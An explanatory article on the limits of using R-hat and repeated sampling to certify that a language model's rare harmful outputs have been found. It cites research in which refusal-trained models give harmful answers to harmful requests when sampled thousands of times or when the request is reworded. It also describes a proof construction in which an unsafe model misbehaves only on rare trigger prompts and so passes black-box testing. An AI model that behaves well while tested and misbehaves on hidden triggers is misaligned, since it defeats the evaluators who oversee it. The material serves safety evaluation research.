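# Can agreement between sampling runs, measured by R-hat, show that a language model's rare failures have been found?

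## What do R-hat, a chain and a rare failure mode mean here?

R-hat measures how well several separate sampling runs agree. Gelman and Rubin (1992) proposed it in *Inference from Iterative Simulation Using Multiple Sequences* for Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that explore a probability distribution in many small, dependent steps. R-hat compares the variation between the runs with the variation inside each run. A value near 1 means the runs look alike, and a clearly larger value means at least one of them differs from the rest.

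People who test language models also sample in runs. A tester might send one prompt to a model a thousand times on each of four machines, measure something about every response, and find that the four batches look alike. We need some probability theory, starting with the distribution that the responses come from, to judge whether this similarity means the batches together show everything the model does with that prompt, including any harmful response it gives only rarely.

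### Language models and independent draws

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The sampling software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it picks a special token that ends the response. The probability of a whole response y₁, y₂, …, y_T to a prompt x is therefore a product:

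P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

If a response has three tokens, whose probabilities given the preceding text are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the response has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, and about one sample in a hundred will be exactly that text. Every possible response has a probability calculated this way, so a model and a prompt define one distribution over texts. That distribution is too large to write out, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰ strings of ten tokens.

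Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before the software picks a token. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the more likely tokens, and some samplers also drop the least likely ones. Either change replaces the model's distribution with another, in which a rare response may be rarer or impossible. The target distribution is the one the sampling is meant to represent, which for plain sampling at temperature 1 is the model's own.

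A draw is one sampled response. The tokens within a response depend on each other, but each new response starts from the prompt alone, so earlier responses don't affect it. These draws are independent because they all come from one fixed distribution and none affects another. A tester can accidentally lose this independence, for instance by leaving earlier responses in the conversation, reusing a random seed, or querying a server that returns stored answers.

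Independent draws are the best case for estimation. The average of a quantity over n independent draws is correct in expectation, and its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n (Fearnhead, Nemeth and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning*).

### Failure modes and their probability

In statistics, a mode is a region that has substantial probability and is separated from the rest by a region of low probability. For a language model, the word can also mean a distinct kind of response, such as a refusal, a correct answer or an answer in the wrong language. A failure mode is a harmful or unwanted kind of response. Its probability p is the sum of P(y | x) over all responses y of that kind.

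The sum matters because a failure mode usually covers many wordings. If ten thousand versions of the same dangerous instructions each had a probability of one in ten million, the failure mode would have p = 0.001. The value of p also depends on the tester's choice of prompt (or mix of prompts), sampling settings, and rule for deciding which responses count as failures, so there is no single number to estimate until those are chosen.

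Suppose that p is 0.001 and that the tester makes 1,000 independent draws. The expected number of failures is one, but the chance of seeing none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The standard error of the sample's failure rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is about 0.001, as large as p itself. A service that answers this prompt a million times will produce about a thousand failures. Because users sample a deployed model far more than a tester does, testers want more assurance than having seen no failures.

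### Markov chains, for when direct sampling is impossible

Many statistical problems don't allow direct sampling. Gelman and Rubin designed R-hat for Bayesian statistics, where the target is usually a distribution over a model's unknown parameters, given some data. A statistician can compute the relative weight of any one setting of the parameters but can't directly draw settings in proportion to their weights. Turning the weights into probabilities would require dividing by their total over all settings, which is normally infeasible to compute.

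The same difficulty can arise with text when a tester wants to sample responses in proportion to their probability under the model multiplied by a classifier's harmfulness score. This product is easy to compute for a given response, but its sum over all responses is hard to compute. The tester could draw ordinary responses from the model and discard most of them, but this wastes nearly every draw when the desired kind of output is rare.

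MCMC avoids computing the total by using only ratios of weights, in which the total cancels. In the simplest version, the Metropolis algorithm, the sampler holds a current state, say one response, and proposes a small random change to it. If the changed version has more weight than the current one, the sampler moves there. If it has less, the sampler moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new weight to the current one, and otherwise stays put. This rule requires that a change and its reversal be equally likely to be proposed. Each state depends only on the one before it, so a run of the sampler is a Markov chain, or chain for short, and its draws are dependent.

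Such a chain can represent the target because MCMC steps are designed to have the target as their stationary distribution. A distribution is stationary if a step leaves it unchanged. Fearnhead and colleagues illustrate this with a marker on the corners of a polygon. At each step the marker moves one corner clockwise, moves one corner anticlockwise, or stays, with probability 1/3 each. If the marker is equally likely to be at every corner now, it is equally likely to be at every corner after the next step, so the uniform distribution is stationary.

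A real chain starts at a particular state rather than at a random draw from the stationary distribution. On a polygon with nine corners, the marker can be at only three of them after one step, and it needs four steps to be able to reach every corner. After many steps, the starting corner hardly affects where the marker is. Practitioners therefore discard the early part of each chain, called the warmup. Gelman and Rubin recommended discarding the first half, but no rule for how much to discard is safe in general. The developers of Stan, a widely used MCMC program, acknowledge in *Notation for samples, chains, and draws* that removing any finite number of early draws may not be enough.

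Fearnhead and colleagues also describe a chain on two separate polygons with no moves between them. The chain stays on the polygon where it started, however long it runs. Practical samplers seldom face an absolute barrier, but they come close to it when moves between two modes are very improbable.

Even when nothing blocks the chain, neighbouring states resemble each other, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand independent draws. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give an equally precise average. For a chain of n states, it is n divided by 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …), where ρ_k is the correlation between states k steps apart. If that correlation is 0.9 for neighbours and is multiplied by 0.9 with each further step, the divisor is 19, and a thousand states have an effective sample size of about 53.

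A stuck chain is hard to detect on its own. In *Inference and Monitoring Convergence*, a chapter for a 1996 handbook, Gelman showed two chains of 1,000 steps each from a model in pharmacokinetics, the study of how substances move through the body. Each chain showed no sign of a problem when plotted alone, but plotting them together revealed that their values hardly overlapped.

The usual remedy is to run several chains from starting points further apart than typical draws from the target. If the chains still end up in the same region, the starting points probably no longer affect the draws. Spreading out the starting points also makes it more likely that at least one chain begins near each important region. Gelman advised starting at least one chain in every mode when there may be several. That advice is sound when a statistician can locate the modes beforehand, but a tester looking for unknown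 failures doesn't know where they are.

### The R-hat formula, worked by hand

R-hat replaces the visual comparison of plots with a calculation. It uses one number per draw, so the tester must first choose something to measure, such as a response's length or harmfulness score. *Rank-Normalization, Folding, and Localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula below as the current standard, where M is the number of runs and N is the number of draws in each run.

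- W, the within-run variance, is the average of the M sample variances, each computed inside one run with divisor N − 1.
- B, the between-run variance, is N times the sample variance of the M run means, with divisor M − 1.
- V, the estimate of the total variance, is a weighted sum of the two: V = ((N − 1)/N) × W + (1/N) × B.

Then R-hat = √(V/W).

B includes the factor N because the mean of N independent draws has 1/N the variance of a single draw. Multiplying by N makes B about equal to W when all the runs sample the same distribution.

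For example, the four responses in one run might have 3, 5, 6 and 6 sentences, with mean 5, and the four in a second run might have 5, 8, 5 and 6, with mean 6. In both runs the squared distances from the mean add up to 6, so both sample variances are 6/3 = 2, and W = 2. The two run means have a sample variance of 0.5, so B = 4 × 0.5 = 2. The total is V = 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2, and R-hat is √(2/2) = 1. The means differ by one sentence, which is no more than one would expect from the variation within the runs.

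If the second run instead gives 11, 14, 11 and 12, its mean is 12 and its variance is still 2, so W stays at 2. The run means, 5 and 12, have a sample variance of 24.5, so B = 98 and V = 1.5 + 24.5 = 26. R-hat is √13, or about 3.6. In Gelman's pharmacokinetic example, the square root of V was about 2.5 and the square root of W about 0.5, so R-hat was about 5.

R-hat can also fall slightly below 1, which is no more reassuring than a value of 1. If the runs all have the same mean, B is zero and R-hat is √((N − 1)/N), which is 0.87 for runs of four draws and 0.9995 for runs of a thousand.

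The formula has a further rationale for Markov chains. When chains start far apart and have not yet converged, V is too large because the run means are still spread out, and W is too small because no single chain has covered the whole target. As the chains lengthen, V falls and W rises towards the true variance, so R-hat falls towards 1. This reasoning holds only if the chains stay more spread out than the target until they converge. Vehtari and colleagues originally required this only of the starting points, but corrected the published article in June 2021 to require it of every intermediate stage too.

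### Splitting each chain in half

Two chains can have the same mean and still be far from settled. For example, one chain might take the values 1, 2, 7, 8 and another 8, 7, 2, 1. Both means are 4.5, so B is zero and R-hat is 0.87. Splitting each chain into its first and second halves gives four runs of two draws, with means of 1.5, 7.5, 7.5 and 1.5. Now W is 0.5, B is 24, V is 12.25, and R-hat is about 4.9. This version, called split R-hat, has become standard because it compares the early and late parts of each chain as well as the chains with each other.

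It is less clear how often this matters in practice. In *The high cost of split R-hat*, the statistician Bob Carpenter asked Gelman for a real case in which the split version caught a failure that the plain version missed. Gelman remembered one, but the example is lost, and Carpenter knows of none for the No-U-Turn sampler (NUTS), a modern MCMC algorithm. Splitting takes little extra work when the draws are already stored, so most users have no reason to leave it out.

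### From 1.1 to 1.01

For most of R-hat's history, 1.1 was usually considered close enough to 1. Stan's manual traces that figure to Gelman and Rubin's 1992 paper, while *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic* (Vats and Knudson, 2020) cites a 2004 textbook by Gelman and others. Gelman's 1996 chapter gives "1.1 or 1.2". The reasoning was that further sampling would bring diminishing returns. If R-hat estimates how much the spread of the results could still shrink with more sampling, then at 1.1 it could shrink by only about a tenth.

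That reading fails when R-hat does not fall steadily. In *General Methods for Monitoring Convergence of Iterative Simulations*, Brooks and Gelman ran five chains on a model of survival times in mice. R-hat dropped below 1.1 at around 1,000 steps, but the chains did not settle until about 2,500. Stopping at 1,000 would have produced a 90% interval for one parameter that actually held about 80% of the probability.

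Vats and Knudson showed that R-hat is approximately √(1 + M/ESS), where ESS is the effective sample size of all M chains together. A threshold of 1.1 therefore corresponds to an ESS of about 5M, or five independent draws per chain, and few people would trust an average of five draws. A threshold of 1.01 corresponds to about 50 per chain. In a random sample of 100 papers from 2017 that cited Gelman and Rubin, 43 used 1.1, ten used a looser threshold, and only 12 used 1.01.

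In 2021, Vehtari and colleagues recommended an R-hat threshold of 1.01, along with at least four chains, an effective sample size above 400, and a version of R-hat that uses the ranks of the draws to handle extreme values better. To support this, they simulated four sets of independent normal draws and shifted one of them. Split R-hat detected the shift only if it was at least a full standard deviation with a threshold of 1.1, but a third of a standard deviation was enough with 1.01. Lowering the threshold also reduced the smallest detectable steady trend shared by all the chains from 30% of the total variance to 2%.

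The stricter figure is an improvement but not a guarantee. Vats and Knudson ran three short chains on a simple bell-shaped target with heavy tails, kept 75 states from each, and got an R-hat of 1.0053, but the estimated distribution was still far from the true one.

### What a coverage certificate would have to be

If testers use a threshold to decide when to stop looking for rare failures, they need to know how often it will falsely reassure them. Let p be a failure probability that the tester would not want to miss, and let α be a small number. A coverage certificate is a test that any model with a failure mode of probability p or more passes with probability at most α, so α caps the chance of false assurance.

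In the simplest example, which does not use R-hat, a reliable judge inspects 3,000 independent draws from the model, and the model passes only if none is a failure. A model whose failure mode has probability 0.001 passes with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, just under 5%, and a model with a more probable failure mode passes less often. The test is therefore a coverage certificate for p = 0.001 and α = 0.05. It does not cover a failure mode with a probability of one in a million, which the test would miss 99.7% of the time.

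α is the chance that a bad model passes the test, which differs from the chance that a model that passed is bad. Suppose α is 5% and 99 of every 100 models tested have the failure mode. About five of the 99 will pass by luck, along with the one good model, so most of the models that pass will be bad. Working out the chance that a passing model is bad therefore requires an estimate, from outside the test, of how common the failure mode is among models.

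Nobody designed R-hat with an α of this kind. In *Maybe it's time to let the old ways die* (2019), Dan Simpson, one of Vehtari's co-authors, calls the 1.01 threshold "fairly arbitrary" and compares R-hat to a car's fuel light: a driver should get petrol if it is on and check the gauge if it is off. Gelman adds in the comments that he decided as early as 1990 not to set R-hat up as a hypothesis test. Even a conventional test of whether the runs agree would limit the wrong error here, because it would cap how often the test flags runs that do agree. To use R-hat as a coverage certificate, someone would have to show that when a failure mode of probability p exists, R-hat falls below the threshold at most a fraction α of the time.

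## What can R-hat add when a model is simply sampled again and again?

A good R-hat is informative about Markov chains because each chain starts somewhere arbitrary and may never reach the target distribution. When a tester samples one prompt repeatedly, every response, including the first, is already a draw from the target distribution. The runs therefore agree whatever the model does, and R-hat can add little beyond a check that the sampling software is working.

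### Why the runs agree

For independent draws, W is an unbiased estimate of the true variance, as Vats and Knudson note, and B is about equal to W because all the runs sample the same distribution. Dividing V by W gives

R-hat² = 1 − 1/N + (1/N) × (B/W)

With only four runs, B is a noisy estimate, and B/W could easily be 0.3 or 2.5. This noise barely affects R-hat because the formula divides B/W by N. If N is 1,000 and B/W is 2.5, R-hat is only 1.0007. B/W would have to be about 21 for R-hat to reach the 1.01 threshold, and for roughly normal measurements the chance of that is less than one in a trillion.

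One check in the bayestestR documentation's *test diagnostic posterior*, a script for testing a statistics package, uses this set-up. It generates four runs of 1,000 independent normal draws for each of two made-up quantities, and their R-hats are 1.0013 and 1.0009.

Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in *Nested R-hat*, use a slightly different formula without the 1/N correction. They proved that with many chains, a long enough warmup and no correlation between successive draws, this version approaches √(1 + 1/N), which is 1.0005 for runs of 1,000 draws and 1.01 for runs of 50. For independent draws, then, passing the threshold depends on the length of the runs, not on what the model produces.

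The derivation does not depend on whether the responses are harmful. If a model gave dangerous instructions in half of its responses, about half of the responses in every run would be dangerous, and R-hat would still be near 1.

A tester might try to fix this by measuring harm directly, recording 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else. If no run contains a failure, W and B are both zero, and R-hat is zero divided by zero. According to R Documentation's *Rhat convergence diagnostic*, the software returns "NA" (not available) whenever all the draws in any one run are the same, because constant draws can come from a quantity that really is constant or from a sampler that has gone wrong. Similarly, a column of zeros could mean that the model never fails or that it fails too rarely to show up. The software therefore returns a value for R-hat only if every run contains a failure. For a failure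 mode with probability 1 in 10,000, the chance of this happening in four runs of 1,000 draws each is below 1 in 10,000.

R-hat has a modest use here as a check on the equipment. If one of the four machines was running a different version of the model, or a different temperature, its responses might differ enough to raise R-hat. But a low value can mislead even for this purpose. If all four machines accidentally use the same random seed and return the same 1,000 responses, the run means are identical and R-hat is 0.9995, yet the tester has 1,000 independent draws instead of 4,000.

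### Four clean runs of 1,000 draws

If the seeds are different and the draws are independent, the chance that a reliable judge finds no failure in any of the four runs is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁰, where p is the probability of the failure mode. The last column of the table shows how often the failure would occur if users sent the prompt a million times.

| Failure probability p | Expected failures in 4,000 draws | Chance that all four runs miss it | Expected failures in a million responses |
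|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 67% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.04 | 96% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 99.6% | 1 |

All four runs miss a failure mode with p = 1 in 10,000 about two times in three, and one with p = 1 in 100,000 nearly always. These figures depend only on the total number of draws, so one run of 4,000 draws or forty runs of 100 would miss either one just as often.

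In a related warning about ordinary MCMC, Vehtari and colleagues pointed out that R-hat, which people usually compute for a mean, gives little information about convergence in the tails of a distribution. This matters for conclusions about rare events. They recommend checking extreme quantiles separately, which helps when the draws include some extreme values, but here the sample contains no instances of the event of interest.

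### The rule of three

A clean sample does justify an upper limit on p. The tester can set the limit at the value of p that would give a clean sample a 5% chance, so that (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.00. Since ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. For 4,000 clean draws the limit is 3/4,000, or 0.00075. The tester can exclude larger values of p with 95% confidence, meaning that a model with a larger p would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The tester can't exclude failure probabilities of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, because both are well below the limit.

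The rule is familiar in medicine, where trials often end with no cases of a feared side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. The review also notes that when companies use the limit to assign a frequency to a side effect, that frequency can be higher than the true one. Likewise, a limit of 0.00075 doesn't suggest that a language model fails 0.075% of the time, and the true rate might be zero.

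*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three for samples of more than 30 (at 30 it gives an upper limit of 10%, while the exact limit is 9.5%). It also advises reviewers to check how thoroughly a trial's investigators looked for side effects before interpreting a count of zero. For a language model, the equivalent check is how many of the failures the judge recognises. If it recognises only half, finding no failures in 4,000 responses rules out only values of p above 0.0015.

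A forecast that ignores the upper limit can be far too optimistic. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts the number of failures in deployment by multiplying the expected number of queries by the failure rate seen in testing. Its tests used 9,000 responses per model, spread evenly over 90 prompts. For a model with no observed failures, the formula would forecast none in deployment, however many queries arrive. By the rule of three, the upper limit would be about 330 failures per million queries from the same mix of prompts, and 3% for any single prompt, since each had only 100 responses.

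Much larger samples can also be too small. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) lists nine combinations of a model and a question template with no failures in a budget of 100,000 evaluations. In each evaluation, the model's answer was the majority vote of eight samples. If the evaluations count as independent draws, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to three in 100,000, so these results don't establish "five nines" reliability (99.999%, or one failure in 100,000). That would take about 300,000 evaluations without a failure. The paper says that failure patterns may emerge with a larger budget.

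### Why no other statistic of the draws does better

A short proof shows that no statistic computed from the draws, whether R-hat or another, can detect a failure mode that never appeared in them.

Any model that fails with probability p has a safe version that never fails, made by discarding each failing response and sampling again until the response is harmless. If the original model gives a response y with probability P(y), the safe version gives each harmless y with probability P(y)/(1 − p).

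1. The chance that n independent draws from the unsafe model all avoid the failure mode is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. Given that they do, the probability of any particular sequence of harmless responses is P(y₁) × P(y₂) × … × P(yₙ), divided by (1 − p)ⁿ. This is the product of the twin's probabilities for the same responses. A clean sample from the unsafe model therefore has exactly the same distribution as a sample from the twin.
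3. R-hat, the average length, a classifier's highest score and every other statistic of the draws are functions of the sample. Given a clean sample, they all have the same distribution for the two models.
4. Suppose a test passes the twin with probability 1 − β, so that β is the chance of failing a safe model. The test then passes the unsafe model with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ × (1 − β), which is at least (1 − p)ⁿ − β.
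5. A coverage certificate must pass the unsafe model with probability at most α. Therefore (1 − p)ⁿ can be at most α + β.

A small example illustrates step 2. Suppose the unsafe model refuses with probability 0.6, answers harmlessly with probability 0.3 and answers harmfully with probability 0.1. The twin refuses with probability 0.6/0.9, or 2/3, and answers harmlessly with probability 1/3. The unsafe model produces a refusal followed by a harmless answer with probability 0.18, and two clean draws with probability 0.81. Given two clean draws, the probability of that sequence is 0.18/0.81, or 2/9. The twin produces the same sequence with probability 2/3 × 1/3, which is also 2/9.

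Solving the inequality in step 5 for n gives roughly ln(1/(α + β))/p draws. With α = 0.05 and β = 0, that is about 3/p, or 30,000 draws for a failure mode with probability 1 in 10,000 and three million for one with probability 1 in a million. Allowing the test to fail 5% of safe models (β = 0.05) reduces the number of draws only to about 2.3/p.

The rule-of-three test, which passes a model only if no draw is a failure, already achieves this limit when the judge is reliable. It always passes the safe twin, and it passes the unsafe model with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So also requiring R-hat to be below 1.01 couldn't reduce the number of draws needed.

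In the example with 4,000 draws and p = 1 in 10,000, any test that passes nearly every safe model must pass the unsafe one at least 67% of the time. A test based only on R-hat does much worse, passing the unsafe model almost always, because runs that contain a failure still agree. With a million draws, the rule-of-three test would almost certainly catch this failure mode, while R-hat would on average be even closer to 1.

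The proof assumes that the tester sees only the draws. A tester who can also read or change the model's internal calculations can use other methods, such as importance sampling, which draws from an altered model that fails more often and uses both models' probabilities to correct for the change. The proof also assumes that all the draws come from one fixed distribution, which is generally not true of Markov chains because they have to converge. Finally, it assumes that the certificate has to work for any model. Someone with good reason to believe that serious failures always come with milder ones could rule out some of the unsafe models in advance, but that reason would have to come from outside the sample.

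*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves a closely related result for prompts drawn from a test distribution, rather than repeated responses to one prompt. In the proof, an unsafe model misbehaves only on trigger prompts, which are drawn with probability ε, and behaves identically to a safe model on all others. The chance that m test prompts include no trigger, leaving the two models indistinguishable, is (1 − ε)ᵐ. Srivastava calculates that detecting a trigger with 95% probability requires 2,996 prompts when ε = 0.001. The proof shows only that 2,996 prompts are enough, and the exact minimum is 2,995.

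### What 10,000 draws per prompt turned up

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that language models have many failure modes in this range of probabilities, so the arithmetic matters in practice. They sent 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five models trained to refuse such requests. They used no jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around that training.

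For each request, they first recorded the model's greedy response, generated by always choosing the most likely next token. They then drew 10,000 responses at temperature 1. A language model trained as a judge scored each response from 0 to 1, and they counted responses scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
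|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With more sampling, the number of requests that drew harmful responses from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5 to about 230. More sampling also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 samples per request, and to more after that.

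These are small open models, so the percentages don't carry over to the strongest current systems. Judge errors could also inflate them, because 10,000 draws per request give even a very accurate judge many chances to be wrong. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would mark 63% of requests as having a harmful response when none did. The 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, but if false alarms were spread evenly over the requests, a rate of 2 in 100,000 would account for all of it. False alarms could explain the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B only if the judge misread that model's refusals far more often.

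Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful response to about 257 of the 313 requests, but that does not prove those requests safe. With 10,000 responses per request, the rule of three still allows each a failure probability of up to 0.0003. R-hat would not have helped to separate the requests with a hidden failure mode from those without one. If the researchers had split each request's responses into four runs and compared the response lengths, the runs would have agreed in both cases.

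*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports the same pattern at a smaller scale. Its estimates of the failure probability were near zero after a few samples per prompt and levelled off only after a moderate number. The paper concludes that shallow testing systematically underestimates risk. When failures are rare and draws are few, most testers will underestimate the risk, but the average of their estimates will still be correct if the draws are independent. For example, if the failure probability is 1%, about 90% of testers will see no failures in ten draws, and the rest will see at least one and estimate 10% or more.

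### Cutting off unlikely tokens

In the cases so far, the draws came from the right distribution but there were too few of them. Draws can also come from the wrong distribution. If all the runs share the same error, they will still agree, because B measures only differences between runs.

A common setting called top-p sampling can cause this. Before choosing each token, the software ranks the candidates by probability and keeps the smallest group of top candidates whose total reaches a cut-off, such as 0.95. It discards the rest and rescales what remains so that the probabilities add up to 1. (The p in the name is this cut-off and has no connection with the failure probability.)

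Suppose that a model's response to a dangerous request begins with "I" 96% of the time, as in "I can't help with that", with "Sorry" 3% of the time and with "Sure" 1% of the time. One in ten of the responses beginning with "Sure" is harmful, and no others are. At temperature 1 with no cut-off, the failure probability p is 0.001, so 4,000 draws will contain four failures on average. With a cut-off of 0.95, the software keeps only "I", and p becomes zero. No number of draws would then produce a failure, and R-hat would stay near 1.

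The tester's conclusion would be correct for the truncated distribution, so it would hold for a product that always uses the same setting. It would not apply to the same model when used by customers who can disable the cut-off or by anyone who has downloaded the weights.

Greedy decoding is the extreme case, since it keeps only one token at each step. Every draw is then the same text, so a thousand draws give no more information than one. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes a prompt whose greedy response was harmless but for which ordinary sampling produced several harmful responses. Someone who checked only the greedy response would have judged the prompt safe.

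Raising the temperature also changes the distribution. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) sampled new responses at temperature 2 to prompts that models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. Depending on the model, between 0.72% and 1.40% of the samples were harmful. The paper calls this a low risk, but it would mean at least 7,200 harmful responses per million. These figures also don't estimate the rate at temperature 1, where the same responses could be much rarer or, in principle, more common.

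### Testing the wrong prompts

The wording of the prompt matters even more. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, with instructions to keep the meaning and not try to trick the model. They estimated the probability of a harmful response to every version. One request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response was about 1 in a million for the original wording and 19% for the rewrite with the highest estimate, which used the phrase "most potently spread".

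A tester who sampled the original wording 4,000 times would almost certainly see no failures and would correctly conclude that p was below 0.00075 for that wording. But the failure probability for a user who phrased the question differently would be about 250 times that limit.

The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but the researchers also checked some of the rewrites by ordinary sampling. For each of 100 requests, they drew 100 responses to the original and 100 to the worst rewrite. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewrites. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%.

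Srivastava calculated how large an error such a mismatch can cause. Suppose trigger prompts make up 1 in 10,000 of the test prompts but half of the prompts in deployment, and that the model's loss, a measure of harm from 0 to 1, is always 1 on triggers and 0 on other prompts. After 1,000 test prompts, any method of estimating the average loss in deployment will be off by at least 0.11 on average for at least one of two models, this unsafe one or the safe one it resembles. In a second construction, where the triggers are scattered as if at random, choosing each prompt based on earlier answers doesn't help much, because the chance of finding a trigger in m attempts is still at most m times ε.

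The natural remedy is to draw test prompts from real use. Each draw is then a prompt and a response, and the rule of three applies to the failure rate over the whole mix of prompts. But records of real use exist only once a model is deployed, and they go out of date as users change what they ask. A low average failure rate can also hide a prompt that fails often. If one prompt in a thousand had the 19% failure probability of Phi-4's worst rewrite and the others never failed, the overall rate would be 0.00019, and 4,000 draws would include no failures 47% of the time.

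## What does disagreement between runs show, and does R-hat notice it?

If runs disagree by more than chance allows, at least one of them doesn't represent the target distribution. Disagreement is therefore more informative than agreement, since runs that agree may all have missed the same failure mode. But when runs differ in how often they produce a rare failure, R-hat usually stays below its threshold, and counting the failures in each run detects the difference much better.

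### What follows from a difference

The fuel-light comparison from *Maybe it's time to let the old ways die* also applies to language models. A clear difference between runs is a warning, but four runs with the same distribution might all be sampling something other than the target, or might be too short to contain a failure.

Disagreement between runs doesn't show which run is wrong, and the majority can be wrong. If three chains find only refusals and a fourth finds harmful responses, the fourth may be the only one to have reached a mode of the target distribution. Vehtari and colleagues note that when chains are stuck in different modes, their estimate of the effective sample size is close to the number of distinct modes found. A tester could use this estimate as a rough count of the modes, but it leaves out any mode that no chain found.

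Once someone has read a single harmful response and confirmed that the judge was right, we know the failure mode exists under the conditions that produced it, whatever R-hat is. That response also puts a lower limit on p, just as a sample with no failures puts an upper limit on it. One failure in 4,000 independent draws excludes values of p below about 1 in 78,000 with 95% confidence, because at those values a sample of that size would include a failure less than 5% of the time.

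### Ten failures in one run

Suppose the tester records each draw as 1 if it is a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that one of the M runs has k failures in its N draws and the others have none. R-hat then has a simple form.

1. One run mean is k/N and the other M − 1 are zero. Their sample variance is (k/N)²/M, so B = k²/(NM).
2. The run with failures has a sample variance of k(N − k)/(N(N − 1)), and the others have a variance of zero. The average over all the runs is W = k(N − k)/(MN(N − 1)).
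3. Dividing gives B/W = k(N − 1)/(N − k). The number of runs has cancelled out.
4. Putting this into R-hat² = 1 − 1/N + (1/N) × (B/W) gives R-hat = √((N − 1)/(N − k)).

With one failure, R-hat is exactly 1, whatever the number and length of the runs. With ten failures, all in one run of 1,000, it is √(999/990), or 1.0045. The table compares R-hat with the probability that k failures would all fall in the same run by chance when there are four runs.

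| Failures, all in one run of 1,000 | R-hat | Probability of this by chance, with four runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0000 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.0005 | 25% |
| 4 | 1.0015 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 1.0045 | 4 in a million |
| 21 | 1.0102 | less than 1 in a trillion |
| 175 | 1.1004 | negligible |

R-hat exceeds 1.01 only at 21 failures and 1.1 only at 175. Burkner and Vehtari recommend a threshold of 1.05 in *Rhat*, the help page for Stan's R interface, which would take 94 failures. *Sampling the Funnel* (2026), a survey of MCMC methods, reports that using 1.01 instead of 1.1 changes practical conclusions more often than one might expect. Here the stricter threshold takes far fewer failures, but 21 is still a lot for a rare failure.

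 For a rare failure, the stricter threshold reduces the number needed from 175 to 21, which is still a lot.

The disagreement shows up inside the formula. With ten failures in one run, B is about ten times W, when the two should be about equal. But R-hat divides B/W by N, so the disagreement barely changes its value. Longer runs don't help, because R-hat exceeds the 1.01 threshold only when about 2% of the draws in the affected run are failures. With runs of 10,000 draws, that means 199 failures in one run.

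Most software splits each run in half before computing R-hat, which changes the numbers slightly. Ten failures in one run then give an R-hat below 1.01, ranging from 1.003 if five fall in each half to 1.009 if all ten fall in the same half.

### An exact test on the same counts

The last column of the table gives the result of an exact test. If the draws are independent and all four runs share one distribution, ten failures are equally likely to occupy any ten of the 4,000 positions. The first failure can fall in any run, and each of the other nine has about a 1 in 4 chance of falling in the same one, so the chance that all ten fall in the same run is about (1/4)⁹, or 4 in a million. Chance is a very poor explanation for that pattern, yet R-hat is well below its threshold.

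When several runs contain failures, the tester can check whether the failures are spread unevenly by shuffling the 4,000 labels among the runs many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that are at least as uneven as the real data. The tester can use any measure of unevenness, including R-hat. R-hat's insensitivity here comes from its fixed threshold, which does not change with the number of draws or the rarity of the label.

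An exact test can detect a faulty run from far fewer failures than R-hat can. Suppose that one of the four machines runs a faulty version that fails 1% of the time and the other three never fail. An exact test at the 5% level needs four failures, since three would all fall in one run by chance about 6% of the time. R-hat needs 21. In 1,000 draws, the faulty machine has about a 99% chance of producing at least four failures and less than a 0.2% chance of producing at least 21.

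An exact test can't detect a failure mode that no run has reached. With no failures, or only one, every shuffle is equally uneven, so the p-value is 1. A tester who checks many kinds of failure will also find some uneven patterns by chance. If 1,000 unrelated kinds each turned up four times, about 16 would occur entirely in one run.

The calculation also assumes that the draws are independent. A Markov chain that enters a failure mode may stay there for many steps, so ten failures in a row could come from a single visit. Shuffling individual draws would treat them as ten independent failures.

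### What software returns when nothing fails

If no run contains a failure, Stan's tools report NA for R-hat, the effective sample size and the standard error, according to a reply in the Stan forum thread *Largest Rhat is NA when one parameter is fixed to a constant*.

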